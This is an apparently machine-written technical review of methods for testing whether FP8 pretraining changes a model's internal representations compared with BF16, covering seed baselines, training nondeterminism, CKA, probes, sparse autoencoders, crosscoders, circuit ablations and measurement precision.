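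Dividing the runs between the formats takes less compute. For a measure that gives one number per run, such as kurtosis, four BF16 and four FP8 values would fall into separate ranges by chance only one time in 35. This assumes that the eight runs are interchangeable, which may not hold if each FP8 run shares its seed with a BF16 run. A strict test can then swap the labels only within pairs, so the lowest probability it can give is 1 in 4 for three pairs, the number in *CurveFP*, 1 in 8 for four pairs and 1 in 32 for six. A very large difference that recurred in another architecture would still be persuasive, and Chen and colleagues base their main claim partly on size and replication.

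If the FP8 runs fall within the BF16 range, this doesn't prove that the formats are equivalent, because the measure may be too crude to detect a difference. Researchers can check this by including a model with a known difference, such as a BF16 model with a few rare features deleted. If the measure can't distinguish that model from the unmodified BF16 models, its failure to distinguish the FP8 models is very little evidence that the formats are equivalent.

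Excluding failed runs can also bias the comparison. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their seed, two of which diverged. If FP8 runs diverged more often than BF16 runs and researchers compared only the runs that did not diverge, the FP8 models would be a more selected group than the BF16 models.

### Why runs with the same seed drift apart

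Even with the same seed, two runs soon diverge. Each training step calculates the gradient at the current weights, so a tiny difference in the weights slightly changes the gradient, and the next update can enlarge the difference.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed. Before the second run, they changed one weight by the smallest amount FP32 allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two runs' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and 10.42 points after three, though both ended near 90%.

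Across 100 runs, changing a single bit caused about as much variation as starting from new weights. Pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of test images after one-bit changes and on 10.7% with new initial weights. The same change had almost no effect in a linear model, but one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether such runs reach different solutions or the same solution in a slightly different form. They blended the weights of two trained image classifiers in varying proportions and measured how far the loss of the blended networks rose above that of the originals. Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to cause a large rise, and reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not remove it. Pairs with a larger rise also had less similar activations.

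A small change made after only 0.5% of training had much less effect, but Summers and Dinneen found nearly the full variation when they switched on the randomness after 10% of training. The papers may disagree because they used different measures and different types of disturbance. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights once, while Summers and Dinneen's randomness continued until the end of training. FP8 rounding also continues until the end, and its errors of up to 5.9% are far larger than a one-bit change in FP32. So an FP8 run and a BF16 run with the same seed should diverge even if FP8 favours no particular solution.

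The instability also appears in language models with a billion parameters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that such models, when pretrained again from the same initial weights and seed, agree barely more than models with different seeds.

Floating-point arithmetic alone can also change the course of later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles. They fixed the seed and changed only how the software divided each batch, which changes the order of the additions. Across six configurations, the model solved between 33% and 46% of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 19% to 85%.

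The reward depended on solving the puzzles and not on admitting failure, so training left admissions of failure largely unconstrained. Training may also leave rare features largely unconstrained, because they hardly affect the loss. If one FP8 model lacks a rare feature that one BF16 model has, the difference could easily be due to chance.

#### A baseline for deterministic software

When Feng and colleagues repeated a configuration exactly, they got the same result down to the last bit in all five attempts. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training software as similarly deterministic. With such software, two BF16 runs with the same seed are identical, so comparing them gives a misleading baseline of zero difference. Any FP8 run would differ from them by more than that, even if FP8 affected training no more than a one-bit change does.

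A fairer baseline for a pair of runs with the same seed is to repeat the BF16 run with one bit changed in one weight. If the repeat ends up as far from the original as a run with a new seed does, sharing seeds has little benefit. The researchers could then give every run a different seed, which would also make the runs interchangeable for the statistical test.

*PolyPythias* (2025) shows how much models ordinarily vary between seeds, using ten seeds at each of five model sizes. This could help researchers choose a measure before they run any FP8 training. Researchers would still need their own BF16 runs, because the size of the variation depends on the model and the training recipe.

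### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Broad changes in which tokens a layer represents similarly | Rotations, rare features |
| Kurtosis | Unusually large values in single coordinates | Features that do not line up with coordinates |
| Singular values | Changes in how evenly a layer spreads its strength over directions | Which features the directions carry |
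| Probes | Whether a chosen property is readable from the activations | Properties nobody chose, and whether the model uses them |
| One frozen SAE | Changes in single features between versions of one network | Features missing from its list, and differences between separately trained networks |
| Separately trained SAEs | Features that appear in only one network's list | Differences between the SAEs themselves |
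| Crosscoder | Features that only one of two networks represents | Rare features, and some that only one network has |
| Circuit ablation | Which parts a network needs for a task | Tasks nobody tested |

Kurtosis and singular values give only a few numbers per layer, so they are easy to compare across seeds. They work best for testing specific hypotheses. Kurtosis is a natural way to test whether rounding creates outlier coordinates, provided that researchers control for the effect of Adam, as in the rotation experiments. Before computing singular values, they should subtract the average activation vector. Neither measure can establish that two networks have learned the same features.

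#### CKA and rare features

Because CKA ignores rotations, it suits separately trained networks, but it can't show whether FP8 makes individual coordinates special.

A small calculation shows how little rare features count. Suppose that a layer represents independent features at right angles to each other, and that an otherwise identical layer lacks one of them. Then

CKA = √(1 − v² / V),

where v is the variance of the missing feature across tokens and V is the sum of the squared variances of all the features. If 99 equally strong features are each active on half of the tokens and the missing one is active on one token in 1,000, then v is about 0.001 and V about 6.2. CKA falls by less than 0.0000001. Even if the layer lacked 1,000 such rare features, the score would still be 0.9999. Ordinary differences between seeds would easily hide that.

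CKA can also be low for unimportant reasons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA changes when two networks represent the same features with different relative strengths. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to otherwise identical representations lowers CKA.

CKA is too high when it is computed on too few tokens. For two unrelated sets of random activations with d coordinates and n tokens, it is roughly d / (d + n). With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.8 for 1,000 tokens and 0.04 for 100,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a version that removes this bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead corrects scores by comparing them with those obtained after shuffling the tokens.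 Shuffling tests whether two networks have anything in common. FP8 and BF16 models surely do, so shuffling can't replace the comparison between seeds.

#### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Researchers might train one to predict whether a word comes from a legal text. They would train a new probe for each network, so differences between the networks' coordinates don't matter.

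Probes are better suited than CKA to studying rare properties because researchers choose the examples, so a property that occurs once in 10,000 tokens can appear in half of the test examples. If probes for many rare properties did worse on every FP8 model than on every BF16 model, that would be good evidence that FP8 training makes such properties harder to read. But a probe can succeed by using information that the network never uses, and a list of properties chosen in advance may not include the ones that FP8 affects.

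#### Frozen and separately trained SAEs

A single frozen SAE, as in Duan's survival test, is suitable for comparing one model run in two formats. It can also work for comparing models fine-tuned from the same starting point, like those of Chen and colleagues.

For models trained from scratch, researchers could train a separate SAE on each and look for features that are active on the same tokens. But SAEs differ even when the underlying network is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features, so a 30% overlap between an FP8 model and a BF16 model would not be evidence of a difference.

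*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in another SAE trained on the same network. Features that usually reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little individual effect, and most are rarely active. Comparing only stable features would avoid many false alarms, but it would also discard many of the rare features that low precision is most suspected of harming.

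An SAE can score well without finding most of a network's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Each design explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most frequent features.

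They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' components at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on how well people or models could interpret the features, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing. Equal scores for SAEs trained on an FP8 model and a BF16 model would therefore be weak evidence that the two models had the same features. Researchers should include a partly random SAE as a control. Chen and colleagues used a similar control and could still detect fine-tuning with an SAE made of random directions, so they needed the trained SAE only to name the features that changed.

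#### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two networks at once. It gives each feature i one strength fᵢ for a token but two directions, dᵢᴬ for network A and dᵢᴮ for network B, and reconstructs each network's activations from the same strengths. The two networks can therefore use different coordinates. The relative length

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both networks represent equally strongly, close to 1 for a feature found only in A and close to 0 for one found only in B.

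Training a crosscoder on both models is the most direct way to search for features that exist only in the FP8 or only in the BF16 model, but it can report false differences and miss real ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the usual penalty on feature strengths made many features look exclusive to one model when they were not. The BatchTopK design reduces this problem by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features per batch. However, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that training a crosscoder to reconstruct both networks favours shared features, so it can overlook real differences. BatchTopK was also one of the designs that missed most of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features.

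Ordinary runs again provide the baseline. If a crosscoder trained on two BF16 models with different seeds finds 200 features exclusive to one model, finding 210 with a BF16 and an FP8 model is weak evidence that precision caused a difference. A feature that every BF16 model has and every FP8 model lacks would be more convincing.

#### Circuit ablations

A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that together perform a task. In an ablation, researchers switch off a component or replace its output and measure how much worse the network performs. Unlike a probe, an ablation tests whether the network uses the component.

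Chen and colleagues' results show why such a test is necessary. Fine-tuning clearly changed which features were active together. Disrupting the features unique to the fine-tuned model's connections changed that model's output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random features. But at two of the three settings tested, the effect of these features relative to that of features specific to the original model was smaller in the fine-tuned model than in the original. They therefore claim that the pattern of activity changed, not that the model computes in a new way.

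Comparing circuits across seeds also requires the right level of detail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research that followed circuits across training checkpoints and model sizes and found that the mechanisms were consistent but the components implementing them varied. It would be a meaningful difference if all the FP8 models needed an additional step, but not if an FP8 model used head 3 for a step that a BF16 model performed with head 7.

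### The precision of the measuring tools

Researchers can also introduce a difference by evaluating the two models in different number formats. If they run the FP8-trained model in FP8 and its counterpart in BF16, the extra rounding noise from FP8 can lower CKA even if both networks have learned the same representations.

For the main comparison, both models should therefore run in BF16, so that any systematic difference comes from the weights. FP32 is better when compute and memory allow, especially for layers with large outliers. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring BF16 values are 16 apart, so rounding can hide small changes in an outlier coordinate. Repeating part of the BF16 measurement in FP32 would show whether this rounding affects the comparison.

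Recording the FP8-trained model's activations a second time, with the model running in FP8, would show the effect of rounding at run time. Researchers should store the activations in at least BF16 and calculate CKA and similar statistics in FP32 or wider, because these statistics involve sums over many tokens.

Both models should also process the same fixed text instead of text they generate. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how small floating-point errors change a model's token probabilities until two runs of the same model choose different tokens. After that point, the runs' activations differ because their input text differs.

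The type of processor used to measure a model can also affect the result. When Chen and colleagues tested a form of preference training at three lengths, switching processors moved the measurements about as far as switching seeds. They first measured the original model and most of the trained models on different types of processor. None of the four models lay outside the range of ordinary reruns after 12 steps, two did after 29 and all four did after 60. When they repeated the measurements on a single type of processor, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew their claim that the effect grew with training.

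#### Training SAEs in low precision

The SAE's training format can also affect the result. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire, 2026), an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested eleven training recipes. The main comparison used SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B over 500 million tokens. The language model always ran in BF16, so only the SAE's precision varied.

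The table gives the reconstruction error at the start of a sequence, relative to an SAE trained entirely in FP32. "State" means Adam's running averages.

| SAE training recipe | Relative error |
|---|---|
| FP8 multiplication, one scale factor per tensor | 0.98 |
| BF16 weights, FP32 state | 0.99 |
| FP32 throughout | 1.00 |
| FP8 multiplication, one scale factor per row | 1.03 |
| The same, with more precise gradients | 1.05 |
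| BF16 weights and state | 1.22 |
| BF16 weights, int8 state with stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| BF16 weights, int8 state | 23.5 |
| BF16 weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.4 |
| FP8 multiplication, int8 state | 30.9 |
| BF16 weights, FP8 state | 65.7 |

FP8 multiplication barely increased the error, although each measurement comes from a single run. Storing Adam's running averages in 8 bits or fewer multiplied the error by 23 to 66, but stochastic rounding reduced the int8 factor to 2.1.

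In Gemma, activations at the start of a sequence were about 14 times as large as usual, and the SAEs' training data included none of them. The test therefore measures how well an SAE handles large inputs of a kind it wasn't trained on, and the gap might be much smaller for an SAE trained on them. All eleven recipes did about equally well on another type of token that was also absent from training but had small activations, so absence from training alone did not cause the failure.

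Standard tests did not detect the problem. With int8 state, the SAE explained 80.6% of the variance in ordinary activations, compared with 81.5% in FP32. Its average probing score over 113 tasks was 0.0027 lower than in FP32, a difference smaller than the variation between FP32 seeds.

The optimizer's precision can change how many features seem to be active. In an SAE design that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, an average of 17 features were active per token with FP32 training and 70 with int8 optimizer state. chanind-goodfire traced this to threshold updates so small that rounding erased them, though the detailed evidence comes from one seed.

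If researchers trained the BF16 model's SAE with an FP32 recipe and the FP8 model's SAE with an int8 recipe, they could mistake the effects of the different recipes for effects of FP8 pretraining. They should train both SAEs with the same recipe and keep Adam's running averages in at least 16 bits. They should also report errors on unusually large activations separately, since an average over all tokens can hide them.
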